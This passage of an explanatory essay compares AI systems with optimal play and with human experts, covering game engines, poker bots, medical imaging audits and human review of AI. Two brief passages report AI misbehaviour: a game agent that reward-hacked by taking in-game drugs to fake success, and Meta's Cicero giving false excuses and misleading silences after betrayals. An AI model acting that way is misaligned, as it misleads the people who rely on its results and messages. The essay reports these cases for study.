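| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | With solver's answers | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
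| Chomp, 10 by 11 | With solver's answers | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The percentages mean different things in the two games. The Connect Four solver prefers faster wins, so a slower winning move counts as a mismatch. In Chomp, the researchers graded only winning positions, where every mismatch turns a win into a loss. On the 10 by 11 board, only one of the 110 possible first moves wins, and the standard program missed it in all 60 games.

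On square Chomp boards, the standard program played perfectly in the paper's example games. The first player can win on a square board with a simple strategy. They take the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length, and then copy each of the opponent's moves in the other line. No such rule is known for rectangular boards in general.

Self-play may be part of the problem. When the standard Connect Four program played against itself, it won 14% of the positions that the solver had scored as lost for it, because the opposing copy failed to take advantage. Training then treated those positions as good. To correct this, Kong and colleagues penalized the network during training whenever it gave too little probability to the solver's best moves. The program still chose its own moves during play.

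The extra training helped the program play flawless games on the 10 by 11 board, but it still chose a losing move in 6 of the 35 random winning positions. The researchers suggest that it had learned the positions that arise from good play and was unreliable elsewhere. This training also requires an exact solver, and anyone who has one could use it to play instead.

These programs are far from the strongest possible. Each Chomp program learned from only 7,000 games, and the study compared them with solvers rather than with people. The study shows that programs trained by self-play can play competently and still fall well short of perfect play, but we can't infer from it how far short the leading chess and Go programs fall.

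### Strong chess and Go programs

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) checked the moves of two of the best chess engines against tablebases in 17 types of ending with three to five pieces. A move counted as a mistake only if it changed the result under perfect play. When the engines chose moves with their neural networks alone, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. On four sets of four-piece positions where the engines' error rates differed by a statistically significant amount, letting them examine up to 400 positions before moving substantially reduced the mistakes of both.

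These figures probably overstate the engines' errors in real games. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, close to that of the best human players but below the engines' full strength. They also tested the engines on all legal arrangements of the pieces, or a random sample of them, and many of these would rarely arise in a game.

Some of the mistakes were unlike human ones. In positions with a queen and rook against a lone pawn, 87% of the Stockfish network's errors came when the pawn was under attack, and people rarely miss that capture. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives a similar example for Leela, whose network misjudged a position with a forced checkmate in two moves, though Leela's search found the checkmate in less than a millisecond.

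Search does not always correct the network's mistakes, however. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. It spent 92.5% of them on one tempting capture, because the winning line includes a sacrifice that looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate. Leela found the answer only after the researchers gave it the first move. Search can even introduce mistakes. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) tested Leela in simpler endings in *On the Road to Perfection?*, and Husna and Müller report that in some of them a short search replaced the network's correct choice with a wrong one.

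Husna and Müller found something similar in Go, using a solver for endgame puzzles in which safe stones separate the remaining fights. When KataGo searched 100 positions, it chose a correct move in 73.6% of attempts at 22 textbook puzzles. With more search, its success rate rose at first but then began to fall, and it failed one puzzle even after searching more than 200,000 positions. These puzzles are deliberately hard, with White winning by only half a point with perfect play, so a tiny mistake is enough to change the winner. In matches against the solver from an easier set of winning positions, KataGo kept the win 90.8% of the time.

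Mistakes like these may have almost no effect on match results. A forum thread, *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, quotes a test of six-piece tablebases with a more recent version of Stockfish. Over about 50,000 games, the score was within 0.2 percentage points of even. A program that plays endings imperfectly can therefore gain almost nothing from perfect information about them.

Most chess positions have too many pieces for any tablebase, but testers can at least check an engine's evaluations of them for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared Leela's evaluations of positions with its evaluations of their mirror images.

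### Why a poker champion can be easy to exploit

In poker the players hide their cards, so a good strategy has to mix its actions unpredictably. Researchers therefore judge the whole strategy by how much a worst-case opponent would win against it, rather than grading each action as right or wrong. In two-player limit hold'em, where bets have fixed sizes, a program called Polaris first beat professionals in a meaningful match in 2008. In 2015 another program, Cepheus, essentially solved the game, meaning that its strategy is still slightly exploitable, but by too little to matter in practice. Computing the strategy took more than 900 years of processor time, and storing it takes 11 terabytes.

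No-limit hold'em lets players choose the size of their bets, so it has more than 10^160 decision points, compared with about 10^14 in limit hold'em. The leading programs of 2016 solved a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, then translated each real situation into the simplified one. Nobody could compute exactly how exploitable the resulting strategies were.

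Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to estimate it from below. Their method, local best response, plays against a program whose strategy it can consult but whose cards it can't see. At first it treats all of the program's possible hands as equally likely. After each action, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would have acted that way with it, and rescales the results to add up to one. It can then work out w, its own chance of holding the better hand. If calling a bet costs c, it values the call at

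w × pot − (1 − w) × c.

For a raise, the method also accounts for the chance that the program will fold. It assumes for simplicity that nobody will bet again, and picks the action with the highest value.

Local best response is a legal way to play, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much and might win considerably more. Against a program that always calls, for example, the best opponent waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything whenever it is more likely than not to win. That earns about 50 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Local best response earned only 34 when it could bet from the start, because it bet everything too early.

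In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs were separated by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand in their matches against one another. Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older programs. Local best response won more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand from each of the four. Folding every hand loses only 750 thousandths, so the programs would have lost less to local best response by doing that. Lisý and Bowling couldn't test the competition's winner before their deadline, but they expected it to be highly exploitable too.

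Tournament results didn't reveal this because they depend on which mistakes the other entrants punish. The leading programs had simplified the game in similar ways, and none was built to look for the others' weaknesses. Much of the loss came from treating different hands as identical. An opponent that sees its own cards exactly can exploit this with a single standard bet size. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1, but local best response won up to 4,020 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1. These figures are lower bounds on how much each program could lose, so they don't prove that Act1 was harder to exploit, but they don't support the tournament order either.

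None of the tested programs was known to be superhuman. Claudico, a program of the same general type, had lost to professionals in 2015. DeepStack, which Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, tested against both people and local best response, is closer to the case that interests us. It recomputes its strategy at every decision, using a neural network to estimate what the later stages of the hand are worth. The researchers proved that its exploitability is less than

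k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, T is the number of rounds of calculation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. Better estimates and more calculation therefore bring it as close to perfect play as desired. But the version that played people considered only a few bet sizes, to keep up a normal speed, and the proof doesn't cover that version.

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 486 thousandths of a big blind per hand, after an adjustment for luck. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. Local best response had beaten the earlier programs heavily, but every version the researchers tried against DeepStack lost at least 350 thousandths per hand.

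This makes DeepStack's strategy look much sounder, but one of Lisý and Bowling's results shows why it isn't proof. They tested a program that distinguished all hands but used few bet sizes. Limited to the same bet sizes, local best response lost 536 thousandths a hand to it, although an exact calculation showed that the best opponent under that limit would win 90. With other bet sizes allowed, local best response won 2,403. A failed attack may therefore mean only that the attacker was too simple or had the wrong options.

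### What would optimality justify?

If a system played perfectly, a reviewer with the same objective and information could never get better results by overruling it, and might get worse ones. There would be no reason to check each move to improve results. But this holds only for the objective and the model of the world used to calculate the moves.

Even a tablebase depends on an objective and a model of the game. Its objective is the result against a perfect opponent, so it treats two drawing moves as equally good. Anderson and colleagues point out that one of them may set the opponent much harder problems, making it the better choice for someone hoping to beat a person. Its model is the set of rules its makers included. If they left out the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, some of its wins would be draws in a tournament.

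Outside board games, writing down the right objective is harder. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems producing surprising solutions. In one, a video-game agent sought out drugs within the game because the resulting hallucinations made it appear to have succeeded. That appearance earned the reward, so the agent did well by its designers' measure. A more capable agent would have been no better for their purposes, and might have found the trick sooner.

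Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, was designed to send messages that matched its plans, and a filter removed messages that would harm its position. When Cicero was about to betray a player, an honest message would have revealed the plan, so the filter rejected every candidate and Cicero sent nothing. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, Cicero would often follow an unwelcome move by apologising for not having seen the other player's message in time. This worked well in the game. But the rule against announcing false plans did not prevent misleading silences or false excuses, so an organisation that wanted an honest negotiator would have needed a different rule.

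People may also want something other than the best average. Zijlstra played against Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of Diplomacy without messages, and thought that its all-or-nothing openings would probably improve human players' average results. He still preferred not to copy one of them fully, because he disliked the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in. If he is right, the opening would raise a player's average score but be a worse choice for someone who values consistency. Calculating the average more precisely can't settle whether a player should prefer a higher average or more consistent results.

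### The alternative also makes mistakes

It would be a mistake to withhold a task from a system merely because it is not optimal. Let J* be the best possible average score, J(p) the system's and J(h) that of the people who would otherwise do the work. The system's advantage is

J(p) − J(h) = [J* − J(h)] − [J* − J(p)].

The choice between the two depends on which falls further short of the optimum, J*. We can compare them without knowing J* because it cancels out.

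Tablebases show that good human players fall short too. Anderson and colleagues examined 880,000 tournament positions with at most six pieces, and 24.6 million from amateur games online. The error rates roughly fitted a simple model in which a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, the chance of a blunder is

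b / [c(n − b) + b].

The best fit for c was about 100 for the tournament players and 15 for the amateurs, who had three minutes each for the whole game. When half of the available moves are blunders, the model gives error rates of about 1% for the tournament players and 6% for the amateurs. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates rise to about 8% and 38%. We can't compare these rates directly with the engines' because the engines faced a different mix of positions.

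How often players err depends heavily on the position. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, erred more often in positions where 90% of possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did where 30% were. In a few common positions, stronger amateurs made more mistakes than weaker ones.

A superhuman player's distance from perfect play matters when something closer to perfect is available. A chess site with a seven-piece tablebase has no reason to rely on an engine's judgement in endings that the tablebase covers. The distance also limits how much further improvement could gain. Most decisions outside games have no exact solver, though, so the choice is between a system and people, both of which make mistakes.

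## What do audits find in medical AI that outscores specialists?

Surgery, later scans or months of follow-up often reveal the right diagnosis, so researchers can count the errors that a program and a group of doctors make on the same patients. An audit also examines which patients the program gets wrong and how much those errors could hurt them. Audits have found serious weaknesses even in a program that beat every doctor tested against it.

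### Why a high AUC does not fix the error rate

A diagnostic program typically gives each image a score, and the hospital treats scores above a chosen cut-off, the operating threshold, as positive. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms.

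To compare programs without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. Let S₁ be the score of a randomly chosen patient with the disease, S₀ the score of one without it, and t the threshold. Then

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀), sensitivity = P(S₁ ≥ t), specificity = P(S₀ < t),

where P means probability and ties count half towards the AUC. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

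The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a new scanner halves every score. The AUC stays the same, but a fracture that used to score 0.9 now scores 0.45, and a clinic with a threshold of 0.62 misses it. The clinic therefore needs to know the sensitivity and specificity at its own threshold, on its own patients.

Easy cases can also inflate the AUC. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (2023) describes a chest X-ray program that detected whether a film showed a tube or catheter with an AUC above 0.99. It did worse at judging whether the device was in the right place, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91 on films that contained one. Adding films without a device raises the placement AUC, because the program only has to detect that no device is present.

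### The hip-fracture study

Some hip fractures barely show on an X-ray, and a delayed diagnosis can mean a longer hospital stay and a higher risk of death. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a program trained to find these fractures using 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The study compared the program with five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, on 200 films with fractures and 200 without. All came from emergency patients who were not in the training data. The radiologists had diagnostic-quality screens but no clinical information from the referral.

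The program's AUC was 0.994, compared with a combined AUC of 0.969 for the radiologists. At its preset threshold of 0.62, the program found 95.5% of the fractures and cleared 99.5% of the intact hips. No doctor in the study exceeded 94.5% sensitivity or 97.5% specificity.

The size of this lead depends on how the researchers counted uncertain answers. Radiologists could call a film a definite fracture, a likely fracture, a likely non-fracture or a non-fracture. The researchers counted only "definite" as finding a fracture because they wanted to know how many follow-up scans the program could save. When they counted "likely" fractures too, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, and its margin of error included the program's score.

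The researchers then ran the program, without retraining it, on 81 films from Stanford University Medical Center. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly lower than in Adelaide. But at the threshold of 0.62 the program missed 10 of the 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75.0%. With so few fractures, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, but even 86% is far below the Adelaide result. The researchers concluded that the drop in sensitivity would make the program clinically unusable at Stanford.

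Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 restored the sensitivity, and the program then found 97.4% of the fractures and cleared 87.8% of the intact hips. A hospital could make the same correction, but only after collecting local X-rays with known diagnoses. The researchers also chose the new threshold after seeing the Stanford results, so it might work less well on new patients.

A radiologist reviewed the program's ten errors on the 400 Adelaide films. Hips with abnormal bones appeared suspiciously often among them, so the researchers searched the whole set and found six hips with severe deformities or Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal structure of bone. Three of the program's errors, including its only false alarm, were on these six hips, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

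Six cases are too few to establish an error rate, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The researchers also chose this group because they had already noticed errors in it, which tends to exaggerate the problem. They treated the result as a lead to investigate.

The program also missed a fracture in which the broken bone was clearly out of line, a mistake the researchers would not expect from a radiologist. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a program's answer, tended to highlight the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, part of a curve that radiologists also check. They hardly ever highlighted the outer edge, even where it was visibly broken. In the missed X-ray, the fragments happened to form a plausible curve on the inner side. The program may have mistaken this for an intact hip, though the researchers caution that little can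 be learned from a single error.

The AUC does not reflect this mistake. It rounded to 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. If the missed fracture belonged to either group, the program must have scored it higher than nearly all the intact hips but still below 0.62.

### How an algorithmic audit works

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out this kind of investigation as a procedure that developers or hospitals can follow. Auditors first write down what the system is for and how it should change patients' care. The hip program, for example, should find fractures in emergency patients so that these patients reach surgery sooner and need fewer extra scans.

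The auditors then trace an image's path through the clinic, from the scanner to the decision that depends on the result, and list what could go wrong. They rank each possible failure by its severity, its likely frequency and whether staff would notice it in time. In the hip audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The researchers left out the chance of noticing because staff could not easily detect most of the failures. The ranking helps auditors decide what to test first, but Liu and colleagues warn against using it as a measure of safety.

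The auditors gather the test data, the results of earlier evaluations and, if possible, the system itself. They then look for patterns in the system's errors and compare its performance across groups of patients. The records already include details such as age and sex, but an expert may have to label the images by hand for other clinically important categories, such as fracture type.

Adversarial testing means changing the inputs to see what makes the system fail. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that the left and right markers on chest X-rays, and the position of the patient's shoulders, could mislead a program for detecting COVID-19. Testers mostly look for accidental failures, since patients rarely want a wrong diagnosis, but a few people might have a motive to cheat. A clinic could earn more if altered scans seemed to justify a procedure, and a patient might want false evidence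 for a disability claim. A clinic that sends thousands of claims to an insurer's program could learn which alterations get through, much as the Go attacker learned by playing against KataGo.

When an audit finds failures, the developer can retrain the system or change its threshold. The hospital can require a human check, send some patients to a doctor instead, or stop using the system. For the hip program, the auditors considered excluding deformed hips if further monitoring confirmed the problem. That works only if staff can recognise those patients before the program reads the film, and Liu and colleagues worry that such exclusions could leave some groups with worse care. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance and withdrawing the system immediately if it falls below that level. To enforce this minimum, a hospital needs a steady supply of confirmed diagnoses,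 which many hospitals do not routinely collect.

### How a good score hides a dangerous failure

Suppose that 1,000 patients have a disease and 20 of them have a rare, dangerous form of it. A program finds 958 of the 980 ordinary cases and 12 of the 20 dangerous ones. Its overall sensitivity is

(958 + 12) / 1,000 = 97%,

but its sensitivity to the dangerous form is only 60%. This is a hidden subgroup failure. Finding all 20 dangerous cases would raise the overall figure only to 97.8%, so a developer who watched that number would have little reason to work on them. An ordinary test might also miss the problem. A sample of 200 patients with the disease would include about four dangerous cases, and the program would find all four 13% of the time.

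*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a real example in a program that detects pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung that can be fatal without treatment. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax films in the test set already showed one. The program's overall AUC was a respectable 0.87, but its AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without, so it did worst on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

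A radiologist spotted the pattern while reviewing the network's errors. The researchers also had a computer cluster the films by the network's internal representation of them. Drains appeared in 17% of the films in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. The same method failed to separate the groups they cared about in a set of bone X-rays, so it can't replace a person's review.

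Comparing groups of patients also requires knowing who belongs to which group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that sorting cases by recorded attributes misses failures caused by unrecorded differences in how a hospital takes its images. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that training methods meant to improve results for the worst-served group typically assume someone can already identify the groups.

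### Diagnosing the hospital instead of the patient

The chest drain was a confounder, a factor associated with both the image and the disease. A program can use a confounder to predict the disease without detecting any sign of it. For example, if emergency patients have more fractures and one scanner serves the emergency department, a program can predict fractures partly by recognising that scanner's images.

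Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays and detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, they could also identify the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and predict whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). Hospital records alone, such as the scanner model and the order's priority, predicted fractures better than the X-rays did (AUC 0.89).

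To see what the network had learned, the researchers built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike. Matching them by age and sex left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.76. Matching them also by body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67, and matching their hospital records as well lowered it to 0.52, no better than guessing. The network might still have been useful in the hospital that supplied the data, but the associations it relied on might not hold in a hospital with different scanners or routines. A doctor could also count the same evidence twice by adding what they know about a patient's fall to a score that already reflects it.

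The Adelaide program did much better in this test. Its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match. The program lost a fifth of its sensitivity at Stanford and struggled with abnormal bones, even though it had already passed this test for confounders, which another hip program failed completely.

### Do newer systems still have these problems?

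Performance at new hospitals is still a concern. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 algorithms did worse on outside data, about a quarter of them substantially worse. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of programs that classify images from pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested a program on data from another centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points.

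Some recent programs outscore human readers, but the size of their lead can depend on the threshold. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026), a chest X-ray program set for high sensitivity found 95.3% of lung nodules, compared with 87.1% for unaided readers. When the researchers set it for high specificity, it found 89.4%, compared with 86.1% for the readers, which reduced its lead from about eight points to three.

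AI looks weaker at detecting rare emergencies in routine use. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025) describes a program that ran in the background on 97,651 X-ray studies. It flagged 24 of the 33 unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention, a sensitivity of 72.7%, with a specificity of 99.9%. A program that never raised an alarm would have been correct on 99.97% of these studies, so overall accuracy would have been a meaningless measure. However, radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain.

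Not every audit finds a hidden failure. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) examined commercial programs that look for blood clots in the lungs and found broadly similar performance across age, sex and type of patient. But it included too few patients from ethnic minorities for firm conclusions. Also, the answers used to grade the AI came from reports that radiologists wrote while it was in use, so its output may have influenced them.

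Language models now give better written advice than many doctors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 100 cases drawn from questions that physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. Twenty-nine doctors, mostly specialists, rated the possible actions, and an error counted as severe only if all three doctors assigned to the case agreed. Depending on the system, following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a critical test.

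The researchers also gave cases to 101 generalist physicians. Even those with an AI assistant scored lower than many of the AI systems alone. But every model's score fell when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice, such as an irrelevant item in the medical history. The harm rates describe selected cases rather than actual patients, and the strict grading often counted advice as missing if the system had only implied it.

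A poor overall result can also hide large differences between conditions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, asked ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, how urgently patients needed care, using 60 descriptions with 16 variations of each. It recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, but that figure covers only two conditions. It made the error in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It made no such errors in 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and two other unmistakable emergencies. In explaining its asthma recommendations, it emphasized that the patient could still speak in full sentences, although other measurements pointed to approaching respiratory failure.

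Irrelevant information changed ChatGPT Health's responses too. One patient had thoughts of suicide and had identified a method. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 responses when the description of the patient contained only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also contained laboratory results and vital signs.

The answer format can also change the failure rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original descriptions to six leading language models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses when they had to choose a letter from A to D, and in 50% when they answered freely. But all the free answers counted as errors told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders placed in the "24–48 hours" category.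 In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three models' scores rose from between 0% and 24% to 100% when they could answer freely. Results from a single format are therefore weak evidence that a model is either safe or unsafe.

It would help if systems signalled when they were likely to be wrong, but in two 2026 studies the signals were weakest where a supervisor would need them. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots underestimated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. KataGo was similarly confident in games it was about to lose. Saliency maps do not seem to help much either. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested adding them to simpler warning signs of a classifier's mistakes. The AUC for spotting those mistakes fell slightly on two outside data sets,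 by 0.009 and 0.023.

### Doctors have blind spots too

Liu and colleagues point out that few health services routinely measure their doctors' accuracy at a particular task. They also cite evidence that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception. A doctor may search only part of an image, or stop looking after finding one abnormality, while a program does neither. It would be unfair to reject a program for failing on a subgroup without checking how doctors do on the same patients.

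| Cases | Measure | Program | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures, subtle (9) | AUC | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Hip fractures, mildly displaced (61) | AUC | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Hip fractures, severely displaced (74) | AUC | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Hips of patients over 80 (225) | AUC | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Lung opacities, with medical devices on the film | Sensitivity | 100.0% | 78.4% |
| Lung opacities, without devices | Sensitivity | 96.7% | 90.2% |

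The chest X-ray results, which come from the high-sensitivity setting, support the doctors' critics. Tubes and other devices made opacities much harder for human readers to find, but not for the program. In the hip study, the radiologists did better than the AI only on subtle fractures, and there were just nine of those. Their AUC was lowest on severely displaced fractures, which should be the easiest to see, so these subgroup figures deserve some caution.

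Counting errors is not enough if some do more damage than others. Return to the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, and suppose that doctors would find 932 of the 980 ordinary cases and 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. The doctors miss 50 patients and the program only 30. If missing a dangerous case does w times as much harm as missing an ordinary one, the total harm is

22 + 8w for the program and 48 + 2w for the doctors.

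The program does less harm than the doctors when w is below about 4.3, and more harm when w is higher. Wu and colleagues counted a severe error as 24 times as bad as a mild one and three times as bad as a moderate one, but they chose those weights to keep the ranking of systems stable and did not base them on measured harm to patients. A hospital still has to judge w for itself, even if the program is more accurate overall.

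The alternative to AI may also be no specialist at all. In Wu and colleagues' study, doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any AI system they tested. A clinic with a radiologist on duty could reasonably reject a program that a clinic with a three-month waiting list should accept.

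## Does human review help when the system is more accurate than the reviewer?

Suppose an AI system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person reviewing its answers would get 90% right alone. If their errors are independent, then in 1,000 cases the system is right and the reviewer wrong 95 times (0.95 × 0.10 × 1,000), and the reviewer is right and the system wrong 45 times (0.05 × 0.90 × 1,000). They disagree in 140 cases, and the system is right in 68% of those. Where they agree, the reviewer has no reason to change the answer. Review therefore raises accuracy above 95% only if the reviewer picks the right side in more than 68% of disagreements.

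That standard is hard to meet. A reviewer who always trusts their own judgement is right in 32% of disagreements and lowers accuracy to 90%. Tossing a coin to settle each disagreement would give 92.5%. Picking the right side every time would give 99.5%, because the reviewer and the system are both wrong in only 5 cases in 1,000.

An equivalent test, which is easier to apply, is whether more than half of the overrides are correct. If they are, review improves accuracy, because each correct override gains one case and each mistaken override loses one. A reviewer who overrules the system in 30 of the 45 cases where it is wrong, and in 20 of the 95 where it is right, raises accuracy to 96%. A hospital can apply this test without first measuring the accuracy of the system or the reviewer, if it eventually learns the right diagnoses.

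Independence is a generous assumption, since people and programs often struggle with the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for correlated errors:

P(both wrong) = e_H e_M + ρ√[e_H(1 − e_H) e_M(1 − e_M)],

where e_H and e_M are the error rates of the human and the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.3 in the example, both are wrong in about 25 cases per 1,000 instead of 5. They disagree in only 10% of cases, the system is right in 75% of those, and even a perfect choice between the two answers gives only 97.5%. Guo and colleagues also derive a level of correlation above which no rule for combining two answers and their confidence levels can beat the better member. Their simple estimate of that level holds only for accuracies near 50%, so it doesn't apply to this example.

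### When should a person decide instead?

Rather than have a person review everything, an organisation can pass selected cases to them. In research on learning to defer, the rule for doing so is:

pass case x to the person if P(person is right | x) > P(system is right | x),

where x is everything the system can observe about the case. Take the earlier example of a program that is right on 98% of routine scans and 70% of difficult ones, while specialists manage 94% and 85%. If one scan in ten is difficult and the specialists read only those, accuracy rises to 96.7%, from 95.2% for the program alone. Online moderation often works this way, according to Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. Models catch the obviously prohibited posts, and people judge the ambiguous ones.

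The specialists help in this example because the program handles difficult scans badly. If the program made the best possible use of x, nobody who saw only x could beat it on average. A person could still do better with private information, meaning facts about the case that the program cannot observe.

The psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken leg" example shows why. A formula predicts from someone's habits that they will probably go to the cinema. An observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should predict the opposite, because the formula doesn't account for such a rare event. But according to a summary on the website CogSci Summaries, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and would be more accurate overall if they always followed it.

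Private information also makes it hard to automate the choice of who decides. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the component making this choice receives only x, so it can't pick out the cases where the person knows more. Suppose the system is right on 90% of a group of cases that it can't distinguish from one another. The person is right on nearly all of the one in 200 that involve a broken leg, but on only 85% of the rest. Because the person's average is lower, the component assigns the whole group to the system. The person therefore needs a way to step in without being asked.

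Another arrangement lets the person choose which cases to hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the most accurate system may then be the wrong one to use. The paper discusses an agent that books flights, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. A traveller takes equal numbers of business and personal trips, and books 95% of the business trips and 70% of the personal trips well. Agent A would book 85% of business trips and 80% of personal trips well, while agent B would book 50% and 95%. Agent A is better overall, but the traveller would delegate only personal trips to either agent. The traveller would therefore get 87.5% of all trips booked well when working with agent A, and 95% with agent B.

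### Should the reviewer set their own opinion aside?

Philosophers disagree about what you should do with your own reasons when a better judge has given a verdict. On the preemption view, which Linda Zagzebski and others have defended for human authorities, the verdict replaces those reasons. The main argument for preemption is that if an authority is right more often than you are, any compromise between its view and yours will tend to make you less accurate.

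Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this view for AI and argues for a total-evidence view, on which users give the system's verdict substantial weight but consider it along with their own reasons. He worries that a strong record makes a system look infallible, and that users who drop their own reasons get none in return from a system that can't explain its verdicts. He argues that users should defer by default, except when the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account.

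The broken leg falls under the last of these. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance of a cinema visit, or odds of 9 to 1, and broken legs are 50 times rarer among people who go than among people who stay home. The odds drop to 9 to 50, or a probability of about 15%. An observer who strictly followed the preemption view would still put the chance at 90%. A defender of that view could reply that the formula is not an authority on people with broken legs, and the two sides would then agree about this case.

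The two views still differ when the reviewer and the system examine the same scan. With the figures from the opening example, the reviewer should accept the system's answer in every disagreement unless something marks a particular one as an exception, which supports the argument from track records. But the reviewer's opinion is still informative, because the system's answer is right 99.4% of the time when the reviewer agrees with it and only 68% of the time when the reviewer disagrees. Someone who discarded their own opinion would be 95% confident in both situations and would miss a good reason to order another test after a disagreement. The total-evidence view therefore does better here, even if the reviewer never overrules the system.

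Lange's conditions are hard to apply, though. He does not say how close two authorities must be to count as comparably reliable, so it is unclear whether a reviewer who is 90% accurate is close enough to a system that is 95% accurate. Users of an opaque system may also struggle to tell what evidence it has used. If they guess wrongly, they can count the same evidence twice or, like the clinicians, find too many exceptions.

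### What happens when people and AI work together?

Experiments suggest that reviewers often fall short of the standard in the opening calculation. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

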